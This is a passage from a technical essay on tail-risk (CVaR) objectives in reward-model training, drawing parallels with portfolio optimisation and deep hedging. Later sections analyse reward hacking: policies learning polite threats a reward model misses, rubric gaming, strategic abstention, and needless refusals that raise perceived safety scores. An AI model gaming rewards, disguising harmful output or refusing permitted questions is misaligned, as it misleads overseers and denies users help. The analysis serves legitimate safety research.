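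Reward models are also less reliable on unfamiliar text, and a search for extreme scores is likely to produce such text. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often gave misleading rewards and made training unstable, sometimes to the point of collapse, so it used only prompts from that data. RePULSe could restrict its prompts in the same way, but its sampler would still search for unusual answers.

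Giving equal weight to every answer that scores below a cutoff would limit the influence of extreme scores. Zhao and colleagues tried this and got worse results, probably because the sampler has nothing to learn from when a batch contains no answer below the cutoff. The exponential tilt always gives the most weight to the lowest score available, which makes it better at finding rare failures but more sensitive to the reward model's errors.

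## How portfolio optimisers exploit errors in tail estimates

Choosing the option with the highest estimated score also selects for errors in the estimates, a problem investors faced decades before anyone trained a reward model. A portfolio optimiser compares portfolios using risks and returns estimated from past data, so the top portfolio usually ranks first partly because chance errors in those estimates favour it. The problem is worse with CVaR than with most risk measures, because CVaR is estimated from the few observations in the tail.

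### Why the best estimate is too optimistic

Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. In their example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

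Among 100 equally good candidates, the highest estimate lies about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. The figure is 2.0 for 30 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. The bias shrinks if the candidates' errors are correlated, as they are for portfolios that share assets, or if some candidates really are better.

The bias is a multiple of the standard error, so it is larger for quantities that are harder to estimate. If returns are normal with standard deviation σ, the average of $T$ observations has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. For CVaR, the usual large-sample formula gives about $2.5\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ at α = 5% and $4.6\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ at α = 1%. For example, an investor might have 500 days of data on each of 100 unrelated portfolios, all equally risky and with an average return of zero. Their true 1% CVaR is −2.67σ, but the one that looks safest will appear to have a CVaR of about −2.15σ.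 If the investor picks it, they will underestimate the tail loss by roughly a fifth.

Mean–variance optimisation, the standard method of portfolio optimisation, selects portfolios with high estimated return and low estimated variance. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, since it favours assets with overestimated returns and underestimated risks. Without constraints, the resulting portfolio can be worse than one that divides the money equally.

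Some dispute how serious this is. Kritzman called it hype in 2006. The book chapter *Error Maximization* lists the hypersensitivity of optimised portfolios among the fallacies of investing, though it agrees that optimisers put too much into assets with overestimated returns. Michaud (2019) replied to Kritzman's article using its two examples. He treated Kritzman's figures as the truth, simulated 60 months of returns from them, optimised on the simulated data, and scored the result with the original figures.

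The first example has eight national stock indices with nearly identical expected returns. At the middle of three levels of risk aversion, equal weights had a utility of 3.0, while an optimiser with perfect information would have reached 3.3 and one that had to estimate its inputs averaged 1.3. In the second example, which has four assets with widely different expected returns, optimisation did about as well as equal weighting. Optimisation therefore does most harm when the candidates are hard to tell apart, because estimation errors then determine the ranking.

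### Perceived and true CVaR

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) tested minimum-CVaR portfolios in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*. Nobody knows the true CVaR of a real portfolio, so they simulated markets in which they could calculate it. Each market had five assets modelled on American stock indices, and one run had three steps:

1. Simulate 50, 200 or 400 months of returns, which are all the investor sees.
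2. Find the portfolio with the lowest CVaR of loss in those months. Its weights must add up to one but can be negative, which means short selling: borrowing an asset and selling it.
3. Record the perceived CVaR, which is the figure the investor sees, and the true CVaR of the same portfolio under the model that generated the returns.

The experiment repeated each setting 50 times and also computed the lowest-variance portfolio from the same data. The tail was the worst 1% of months, so a 50-month sample contains only half a tail observation on average, and its estimated CVaR is the loss in the worst month.

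Returns followed one of three models. In the first, they were normally distributed. In the other two, there was a 5% chance each month of a shock that hit all five assets together. The size of the shock followed an exponential distribution in one model and a power law in the other, which makes extreme values more common. The table shows the range of losses over the 50 runs, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per month.

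| Returns | Months of data | Minimum variance: true CVaR | Minimum CVaR: true CVaR | Minimum CVaR: perceived CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 465–560 | 465–723 | 165–380 |
| Normal | 200 | 463–481 | 466–657 | 314–494 |
| Normal | 400 | 463–472 | 464–562 | 377–497 |
| Exponential tail | 50 | 2,298–2,391 | 2,204–11,120 | 188–4,706 |
| Exponential tail | 200 | 2,332–2,374 | 2,202–4,258 | 1,020–4,738 |
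| Exponential tail | 400 | 2,339–2,376 | 2,194–2,876 | 1,240–3,439 |
| Power tail | 50 | 990–2,151 | 1,043–2,758 | 255–687 |
| Power tail | 200 | 974–1,764 | 1,007–1,403 | 480–837 |
| Power tail | 400 | 980–1,580 | 988–1,177 | 555–946 |

With 50 months of normal returns, the highest perceived CVaR, 380, was below the lowest true one, 465, so every investor in the simulation would have underestimated the risk. Minimising variance gave a portfolio with a lower true CVaR than minimising CVaR did, because a variance estimate uses all 50 months.

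The errors were largest with the exponential tail. A 50-month sample has about an 8% chance of containing no shock, so around four of the 50 investors probably saw none. The lowest perceived CVaR was 188, which an investor might see in the normal market, but no portfolio in these runs had a true CVaR below 2,200. One portfolio had a true CVaR of 11,120, so its average loss in the worst 1% of months would exceed the whole investment. Losing that much requires large short positions.

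CVaR can be worth optimising when there is enough data, as in the power-tail market. With 50 months of data, minimum variance still did slightly better. With 200 months, the worst minimum-CVaR portfolio had a true CVaR of 1,403, compared with 1,764 for minimum variance, and with 400 months the figures were 1,177 and 1,580. This is probably because shocks in this market hit the more volatile assets harder, so the choice of weights can reduce the losses. In the exponential market, the random part of a shock takes the same amount from every asset, so no choice of weights can avoid it. However, 200 months is almost 17 years, and Lim and colleagues note that risk managers rarely use data older than five years because markets change. Even with 400 months, the perceived CVaR in the power-tail market was always below the lowest true CVaR.

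Lim and colleagues also estimated the CVaR of randomly drawn portfolios in the normal market, to separate the effect of optimising from ordinary estimation error. Those estimates were slightly too low on average. The estimates for optimised portfolios were generally much further below the true values, so most of their error came from the optimisation.

Investors usually want a certain return as well as low risk, and expected returns are hard to estimate. Lim and colleagues therefore tested an investor who knows the true expected returns and minimises CVaR for a target return of 40 basis points a month. Knowing the expected returns did not protect the investor from errors in the tail. With 50 months of normally distributed returns, the true CVaR ranged from 621 to 942, while the investor's estimates ranged from 171 to 588. Minimising variance for the same target gave a true CVaR of 613 to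 691.

### Assets that dominate by chance

With few observations and no limit on short selling, the error can become infinite. In the simplest case, from *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* (Kondor, Pafka and Nagy, 2005), an investor minimises the worst loss in a sample of two assets over two months. Suppose asset A returned 2% and then −1%, while asset B returned 1% and then −3%, so A did better in both months. An investor who put 100 dollars in A would have lost 1 dollar in the worse month. If the investor had also short-sold 1,000 dollars of B to hold 1,100 dollars of A, the portfolio would have gained 12 dollars in the first month and 19 in the second. A larger position would have gained more in both months, so the estimated risk has no minimum. If A returns 1% and B returns 3% in the next month, the portfolio with the short position loses 19 dollars.

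When the two assets have independent normal returns, one of them beats the other in both months half the time. For $N$ assets and $T$ months, Kondor and colleagues find that a minimum exists with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{T-1}} \sum_{k=N-1}^{T-1} \binom{T-1}{k}.$$

With ten assets, about a third of samples have no minimum at 20 months, and about one in 7,000 at 40 months. Samples go from usually lacking a minimum to usually having one at around two observations per asset, and the change is more abrupt for larger portfolios.

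Caccioli and colleagues call this a mirage of arbitrage, because the data appear to show a riskless profit. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) show in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* that it affects every coherent risk measure. This follows from two of the conditions for coherence given earlier. Suppose that buying A and short-selling the same amount of B gained at least $d$ in every observed month. Adding $k$ such positions to a portfolio raises every outcome by at least $kd$, so a coherent measure must improve by at least $kd$, and $k$ has no upper limit. The quantile meets the same two conditions, so it fails in the same way. Variance does not have this problem, because it also penalises unusually large gains and cannot fall below zero.

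An optimiser that maximises CVaR will expand a position as far as it can if the position's average return over its worst α fraction of months is positive, even if it lost money in some of them. Suppose a position lost 1% in one month out of 20 and gained 2% in each of the others. At α = 5%, the tail is the one losing month, so the CVaR is −1% and the optimiser won't expand the position without limit. At α = 10%, the tail holds two months with an average return of +0.5%, so the optimiser will buy as much as it can.

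### How much data a reliable portfolio needs

Caccioli and colleagues calculated how many observations an investor needs to come close to the best possible portfolio. They assumed many assets with independent, identically distributed normal returns, so the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. The table gives the number of observations needed per asset for each level of error, which is the percentage by which the optimised portfolio's true CVaR of loss exceeds that of the best portfolio.

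| Error | α = 2.5% | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 47 | 33 | 26 |
| 10% | 35 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

At the regulatory level of α = 2.5%, a portfolio of 100 stocks needs 3,500 observations (14 years of daily data) for a 10% error and 7,200 (almost 29 years) for a 5% error. In Lim and colleagues' simulations, the investors with 50 months of data on five assets had only ten times as many monthly observations as assets.

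In simulations with the heavier-tailed Student distribution described earlier, reducing the error to 5% at α = 2.5% took about 3.7 times as much data. That would be over a century of daily returns for 100 stocks.

Widening the tail uses more of the data but helps little. Going from α = 2.5% to α = 30% puts twelve times as many observations in the tail but reduces the data needed for a 5% error by less than a factor of three. The wider tail also includes more ordinary months, which makes it easier for a long-short position to look profitable by chance. The minimum number of observations per asset needed for a solution to exist therefore rises as the tail widens. At α = 100%, where only the average counts, any difference between two assets' average returns in the sample leads the optimiser to take an unlimited position.

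As the number of observations per asset falls towards the minimum, the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio grows without limit while its perceived CVaR falls to zero. A low perceived CVaR is therefore not evidence that the portfolio is safe.

An investor who knows the shape of the return distribution needs less data. Caccioli and colleagues find that fitting a normal distribution to returns that really are normal reduces the observations needed for a 10% error at α = 2.5% from 35 per asset to seven. *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) shows that, even then, some samples have no optimal portfolio. In real markets, the investor would also have to guess the shape of the tail, about which the data contain the least information.

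Banning short selling guarantees that a minimum exists, but Kondor and colleagues argue that it hides the instability and does not remove it. Many portfolio weights are then zero, and the set of zero weights changes from sample to sample. Such a limit caps the loss from a chance pattern in the sample, but the pattern still determines the portfolio. Penalties on large positions have a similar effect.

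Caccioli and colleagues conclude that nobody should use expected shortfall to optimise portfolios. They answer the objection that regulators intend it only for measuring risk by arguing that a limit on a risk measure easily becomes an objective. A bank that must keep its expected shortfall below a limit will look for portfolios that appear to do so, which brings back the selection bias. Their conclusion is sound for large portfolios with short histories, but it is too sweeping for a market like the power-tail one with 200 months of data, where minimising CVaR gave the safer portfolios.

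### Hedging policies that learn to speculate

Banks have also trained neural networks to trade, using data from a simulator that can produce as many outcomes as the developer wants. The task is usually hedging. A bank that sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, loses money if the share price rises far enough. It can offset this loss by holding some of the shares. In deep hedging, reinforcement learning trains a policy on simulated price paths to choose how many shares to hold each day, so as to reduce the risk in the final profit or loss.

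Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Hedging* that such a policy also learns to profit from drift, the average rise or fall of prices in the simulator. In a simulator fitted to ten years of rising share prices, simply holding shares looks profitable. They show that, with an exponential utility function and no trading costs, the trained policy is the sum of a strategy that hedges the option and the strategy the policy would follow if it had nothing to hedge.

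Drift is hard to estimate. Five years of daily returns are about 1,250 observations, so if returns have a standard deviation of 1% a day, the estimated drift has a standard error of about 0.03% a day. A typical drift is not much larger than that. Simulating more paths does not reduce this error, because every path uses the same wrong drift, just as extra rollouts do not correct a reward model's errors.

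They fix this by removing the drift before training the hedge. They first train a policy with nothing to hedge, so it learns the most attractive speculation in the simulator. With exponential utility, they then weight each simulated path in proportion to $e^{-g}$, where $g$ is this policy's gain on that path. Finally, they train the hedging policy on the weighted paths.

For example, suppose a price rises by 1 with probability 60% and falls by 1 with probability 40%. With the utility function $1 - e^{-g}$, the speculator's best position is about 0.2 units. Weighting the probabilities by $e^{-0.2}$ for a rise and $e^{0.2}$ for a fall makes them 50% each, which removes the drift. The weights remove the drift in general because, at the speculator's optimum, a slightly larger position neither raises nor lowers expected utility. The price change multiplied by marginal utility must therefore average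 zero, and marginal utility is the weight.

Buehler and colleagues applied the method to a simulator fitted to the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index, and its options. After reweighting, the remaining drift was smaller than the cost of trading, and a new speculator trained on the weighted paths earned almost nothing. In a second simulator, they trained one hedging policy with the drift and one without, then slightly shifted the path probabilities. The first policy's results became much worse, while the second's barely changed. They chose shifts that would hurt a policy relying on the drift, so the test shows that such a policy is fragile, but not how often real markets would move against it.

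François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of CVaR level affects speculation in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* In delta hedging, the textbook method, the number of shares held depends on how sensitive the option's price is to the share price. They trained one policy at each of eight confidence levels, subtracted the delta hedge from each policy's positions, and examined the remaining trades. The share price started at 100 and the option cost 3.16. The table shows six of the levels, with CVaR again measured as a loss.

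| Confidence level | α | Average profit of the remaining trades | CVaR of the remaining trades | Rank correlation of policy with delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.37 | −1.31 | −0.27 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.37 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| 85% | 15% | −0.04 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.23 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 5% | −0.37 | 2.12 | 0.97 |

At confidence levels of 50% and below, the policy largely stopped hedging. Its positions had almost no relation to the delta hedge, and the remaining trades earned a high average profit at the risk of very large losses. At 85% and above, the policy followed the delta hedge closely, and the remaining trades lost a little on average, as insurance normally does. François and colleagues tested no levels between 50% and 85%, so it is unknown where in that range speculation stops.

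The average profit is almost identical at all the lower levels, probably because the policy was already buying as many shares as its borrowing limit of 100 allowed. Without the limit, it might have bought far more.

In these results, the policy exploited the CVaR objective itself rather than errors in estimating it. At the 50% level, CVaR counts so many ordinary outcomes that gains from a rising market can outweigh severe losses. François and colleagues knew the market model exactly, and they trained the policy on 400,000 simulated paths and tested it on 100,000 new ones. On the new paths, the policy's CVaR at that level was 0.79 lower than the delta hedge's, so the improvement in the objective was real.

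*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) explains when a known market allows unlimited speculation, assuming a single trading period and no limits on positions. CVaR is safe from such speculation if and only if the possible outcomes can be reweighted so that no asset has any drift, using positive weights that all stay below some number smaller than 1/α. In the 60/40 example, removing the drift takes weights of 0.83 for a rise and 1.25 for a fall, so the condition holds when 1/α is greater than 1.25, which means α below 80%. At α = 90%, the worst outcomes consist of all the falls and most of the rises, and they average +0.11 per unit held. Doubling the position doubles this figure, so an optimiser would never stop buying. CVaR with a smaller α stays safe under more drift, but only a measure as strict as the worst possible outcome rules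 out unlimited speculation in every market.

François and colleagues suggest that removing drift might not be enough, because with CVaR at the 50% level, the remaining trades are speculative but do not formally count as arbitrage. This objection seems weak, since Buehler and colleagues remove the expected gain of every trading strategy, including those that are not arbitrage under CVaR. The objection would apply to a method that removed only formal arbitrages.

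### When optimisers exploit errors

An optimiser starts to exploit sampling error when it uses the same observations to select a portfolio and to score it. An investor who tested one of Lim and colleagues' minimum-CVaR portfolios on another 50 months of data would get a less biased estimate of its risk, but would still hold a bad portfolio. If the investor then kept optimising and testing on those same 50 months until a portfolio passed, the new data would become part of the selection too.

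The score can drift further from the truth when the optimiser has more free choices per observation and when the risk measure uses fewer observations. Five assets are few for a bank, but at α = 1% the investor with 50 months of data was fitting the weights of those assets to a single month. Limits on positions determine how much damage an error can do. In the two-asset example, an investor who could sell short stood to gain an unlimited amount from a small difference between two returns, while an investor who could not sell short gained nothing from it.

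A simulator can generate as many observations as training needs, but they all rest on the same assumptions. The hedging policies trained on hundreds of thousands of simulated paths and still learned to exploit drift, the one feature that was profitable in every batch. Training would have gone the same way whether the drift was a simulator error or a true property of the market, and the difference would matter only once the bank traded with real money.

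## Whether a policy can exploit a reward model's errors in the tail

A policy can exploit an error only if the error lasts long enough for training to act on it. Chance errors from a small sample change with every new batch of rollouts, while a fixed reward model gives a misjudged answer the same wrong score each time.

### Sampling error in fresh batches

A crude estimate of CVaR at α = 12.5% draws eight rollouts and takes the worst one. Suppose a normal rollout scores 10, a failure scores −1,000, and the reward model makes no mistakes. If failures have probability $p$, and $p$ is no more than 12.5%, the true CVaR and the expected estimate are

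$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{12.5\%}(R) = 10 - 1010 \cdot 8p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{worst of 8}] = 10 - 1010\big(1-(1-p)^8\big).$$

| Failure rate | True CVaR | Expected worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| 1% | −70.8 | −68.0 |
| 10% | −798 | −565 |

The estimate is too high on average because a batch with two failures gets the same value as a batch with one. At a failure rate of 10%, batches often contain two failures, but at 0.1% they almost never do, so the bias is negligible for rare failures.

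The estimate is noisy. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is 10 in 99.2% of batches and −1,000 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 90. A developer would have to average roughly 8,000 batches to reduce the standard error to one point.

A CVaR estimate is biased upward if its threshold is set from the same batch used to compute it. Such an estimate maximises Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula over η on that batch, so the chosen η is partly fitted to chance variation in the rollouts. For an η fixed beforehand, the expected estimate is $\eta - \mathbb{E}[(\eta-R)_+]/\alpha$. The true CVaR is the maximum of this expression over η, so a fixed η never overstates CVaR in expectation. At a failure rate of 10%, η = 10 gives −798 on average, which is exactly right, and η = 0 gives −800. A threshold learned from earlier batches, like the one Liu and colleagues train, also never overstates CVaR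 in expectation on a new batch.

Small samples have the same effect on estimates of financial risk. *Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016) tested several standard estimators of the 5% VaR on windows of 50 observations. Losses exceeded the standard estimates up to 29.2% more often than they exceeded an unbiased one. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) reports that expected shortfall needs a larger correction than VaR at the same level. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop and Godin, 2021) reports that averaging the losses in the tail works poorly at very extreme risk levels.

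When the failure rate falls slightly from 10%, the worst-of-eight objective rises only 48% as much as the true CVaR, compared with 99% as much when the rate falls slightly from 0.1%. During training, this bias weakens the incentive to remove common failures but doesn't reverse it.

The random part of the error mostly cancels over many updates because it doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction. Unlike the investors in the portfolio simulations, a policy takes a small step on one batch and then draws another. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, a constant error moves the policy 10,000 steps, while random errors typically move it about 100. Noise still slows training, and one very unlucky batch can do damage.

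This argument depends on fresh data, but the prompts used in reward-model training are usually a fixed list. If no prompt on that list triggers a certain failure, sampling more answers won't reveal it. Developers can also reintroduce the selection bias by training many versions of a policy and keeping the one with the best CVaR on a single test set.

### Failures that the reward model misses

Suppose 0.5% of a policy's rollouts are failures worth −10, the rest are worth 5, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. At α = 1%, failures make up half of the tail, so the CVaR is (−10 + 5)/2 = −2.5. The policy could replace the failures with good answers worth 5 or with equally harmful answers that the reward model scores 5, and the reward model's scores would be the same either way.

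| Policy | Perceived mean | True mean | Perceived CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.925 | 4.925 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Failures repaired | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Failures replaced by missed ones | 5 | 4.925 | 5 | −2.5 |

Exploitation and repair each raise the perceived CVaR by 7.5 and the perceived mean by 0.075. The tail objective therefore makes the reward for both 100 times as large as under the mean objective, without favouring either. The outcome depends on which change the policy learns more easily.

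The factor of 100 comes from another way of writing CVaR, as the average reward under the least favourable weighting of the rollouts:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}[qR], \qquad 0 \le q \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[q] = 1.$$

Rollouts below the α-quantile get the maximum weight, 1/α, so an error confined to the tail can shift CVaR by 1/α times as much as it shifts the mean. Errors spread evenly over all rollouts are not amplified, because the weights average to one. If every score is within half a point of the truth, the CVaR computed from those scores is also within half a point of the true CVaR, however small α is. Reward models that are accurate on average can still have large errors on a few harmful answers, and CVaR can amplify those errors.

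Scattered errors are hard to exploit. Suppose the reward model misses one failure in ten at random. The perceived CVaR starts at −1.75 and the true CVaR at −2.5. If training removes all the failures that the model detects, the perceived CVaR rises to 5 and the true CVaR to 4.25. Both improve by 6.75 points, so the gap between them stays at 0.75. Training would make the policy safer, though the developer would still overestimate its safety. When the policy exploits the errors, the gap grows during training, from 0 to 7.5 in the table.

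Systematic errors are more dangerous because a network can learn the pattern. If a reward model detects threats mainly by their violent vocabulary, then vocabulary best separates low scores from high ones in every batch, and a policy trained on these scores can learn to threaten people politely. This may also require a smaller change to the policy than learning not to threaten, because polite threats are close in content to the original ones. Chaudhary and colleagues printed an early example of a superficial repair, in which RA-RLHF continued a scathing film review with praise for the acting.

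The KL penalty slightly favours repair, in which good answers replace the detected failures, over substituting missed failures. Suppose the reference model writes missed failures 1% as often as detected ones, so in 0.005% of rollouts. Substitution makes missed failures about a hundred times more likely and adds about 0.023 to the divergence, while spreading the same probability over all the good answers adds 0.005. At $\beta = 0.2$, the difference is less than 0.004 points, which is negligible compared with a gain of 7.5. The penalty has a larger effect when the CVaR is calculated on the penalised reward, as in Liu and colleagues' objective. Each missed failure then loses about 0.9 points and falls into the tail, so substitution raises the CVaR by about 7.0, compared with 7.5 for repair, which is still only a weak incentive for repair.

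Some scoring systems give little weight to whole kinds of failure. Many developers now score answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require something to be absent, or require the judge to check whether a statement is true, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first group that the policy satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of the second from 51.6% to 49.6%.

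With such a rubric, an answer that covers every required point but adds a dangerous instruction would still score well. The lowest scores would go mostly to incomplete answers, so a CVaR objective would make the policy more thorough without making it less likely to give dangerous instructions.

### Good answers with bad scores

A false alarm has the opposite effect, making the policy appear less safe than it is. Suppose every rollout is worth 5, but the reward model scores 0.5% of them −10. These might be correct answers about a drug's safe dose, which resemble harmful answers about overdoses. At α = 1%, the perceived CVaR is −2.5, while the true CVaR is 5.

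The policy can raise its score by refusing to answer these questions. If a refusal is worth 1 and the reward model scores it correctly, the perceived CVaR rises from −2.5 to 3, while the true CVaR falls from 5 to 3. Under an average-reward objective, the same refusals would raise the perceived mean by only 0.055, which a modest improvement in other answers could match.

The loss can spread beyond the misjudged answers, because the policy is likely to also refuse similar questions whose answers the reward model would have scored correctly. The objective does little to stop this, because it doesn't penalise a safe but useless answer worth 3 when the threshold is below 3, even if the policy could have answered the question well.

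The usual remedy for missed failures, lowering a reward model's scores to guard against overestimates, can increase false alarms. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses this remedy but warns that too much pessimism makes good policies look bad, so that training excludes them.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes reward hacking in legal reasoning models as strategic abstention. The reward used in training depended on surface features such as citations and legal vocabulary. Over about 15,000 reward calls, it climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the training reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. This shows that a policy can keep raising its training reward without improving at the task. The experiment maximised average reward, so it doesn't show how CVaR would have changed the result.

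### How flipped labels affect CVaR training

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) separate the two kinds of error mathematically. In each of $K$ episodes, their learner produces one rollout, and an annotator compares it with a fixed reference rollout. The learner then updates its reward estimate, so the reward model isn't fixed. An adversary sees every comparison label and may flip up to $C$ of them in total.

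Ni and Lai measure regret, the value lost while learning, in terms of CVaR. When the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions, their algorithm keeps regret within a bound of the form

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} \;+\; \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is a lower limit on how strongly an annotator's choice responds to a difference in reward. The left-hand term is the cost of ordinary statistical error, and the other is the cost of the flipped labels. Lowering α from 10% to 1% multiplies the statistical term by about 3.2 and the flipped-label term by 10.

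The weights $q$ in the formula for CVaR explain the difference. Let $W_k$ be the uncertainty about the reward of the rollout in episode $k$ and $q_k$ the rollout's weight. The regret is roughly the sum of $q_k W_k$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_k q_k W_k \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k q_k}\;\sqrt{\sum_k q_k W_k^2} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_k W_k^2}.$$

The weights average one, so their sum is about $K$. The sum of squared uncertainties grows only logarithmically, because each comparison reduces the learner's uncertainty about similar rollouts. The result is proportional to $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$. This averaging doesn't work for flipped labels, since an adversary may aim its flips at the rollouts in the tail, so that part of the proof uses the largest possible weight, $1/\alpha$.

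Ni and Lai assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features, and that the learner knows an upper limit on the number of flips and can find exactly the best policy for any given reward. They prove an upper bound, so a better algorithm might be less sensitive to each flip. But a one-step example in the paper shows that some sensitivity is unavoidable. If a reward is 0 with probability $p$ (at most α) and 1 otherwise, the CVaR is $1 - p/\alpha$, so misjudging $p$ by ε changes the CVaR by ε/α.

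That example also explains why statistical error is not always small. If the learner has to estimate how the environment responds to its actions, the bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{K}/\alpha$. This term applies to robots and agents that use tools, but not to a language model that only writes text.

If the number of flips is fixed, both terms of the per-episode bound approach zero as episodes accumulate. A fixed share of flipped labels, $C = fK$, better represents a systematic error. The statistical term then still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K\alpha}$, but the term for the flips stays proportional to $f/\alpha$ no matter how long training lasts. The guarantee is of little use unless $f$ is well below $\alpha$.

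The analysis is probably too optimistic for ordinary reward-model training. Ni and Lai's learner gets a new comparison for every rollout, which can reveal that it has overrated an answer. A policy trained on a frozen reward model never gets this correction. The analysis also assumes that its linear form for the reward is exactly right, which rules out errors caused by the reward model's design rather than its data.

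Ni and Lai ran simulations with two steps per episode, nine available actions and four possible outcomes. Each run lasted 6,000 episodes, and they tested four strategies for choosing which 20 labels to flip. Their algorithm, which limits the influence of comparisons the learner is very uncertain about, had an average regret between 2,603 and 2,700. Average regret for a version without this limit was between 5,367 and 5,505. A learner that ignored the possibility of flips sometimes had lower regret than the version without the limit, but with 80 flips its confidence set excluded the true reward at some point in every run.

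These experiments support the algorithm's method of handling flipped labels, but they all used α = 20%, so they don't test whether the damage grows as 1/α.

### Over-scored rollouts

A lower-tail objective has the advantage of giving the policy no reason to seek absurdly high scores. Suppose a reward model gives a meaningless string a score of 1,000. A policy that writes this string in 1% of its answers raises its average reward by about 10. Its 1% CVaR hardly changes, because the string scores above the cutoff for the worst 1% of answers.

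Reward-model errors at the top of the score range are a serious problem for average-reward training. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much each part of the range matters. They assume that the true rewards of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ then weights an answer with score $u$ in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the answers with the top 10% of scores get 63% of the probability, and those with the bottom 10% get less than 0.01%.

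In their calculations, a reward model that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly leads to a nearly optimal policy at moderate divergence, even if it misjudges all the others. Their experiments support the emphasis on ranking the best answers correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics and measured how often its answers beat a stronger model's. Refining the rubrics to distinguish between several very good answers raised this win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions.

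CVaR instead requires the reward model to be accurate about which answers belong in the worst α fraction and how bad they are. A reward model that is nearly ideal by the standard of *Chasing the Tail* could therefore be a poor guide for a tail objective, since it might give dangerous and dull answers the same score. A bad answer also needs a much smaller scoring error to escape the tail than to reach the top. Under average-reward training, a policy gains nothing from a harmful answer that scores like an average one, but under CVaR it can gain by replacing a low-scoring failure with that answer.

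### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the most extreme case of over-scoring. They write the perceived reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average perceived reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

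The construction takes all answers that score above $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average, since a fraction $c/t$ of answers now score more than $t$. The divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)},$$

where $\bar F(t)$ is the probability that the reference model exceeds $t$. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero. The policy copies the reference model almost all the time and very rarely writes something with an enormous score. If the high scores come from errors, its true reward is no better than the reference model's.

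If a reward model's error has light tails, a policy that diverges only slightly from the reference policy can gain only a little reward by exploiting it. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. One model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. They also used an optimiser to search for inputs with very high scores. Writing the highest-scoring input in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points but increase the divergence by 13.35, because the language model was so unlikely to write it. They note that a stronger search might find worse examples, and that future rewards could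 have heavy-tailed errors. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe.

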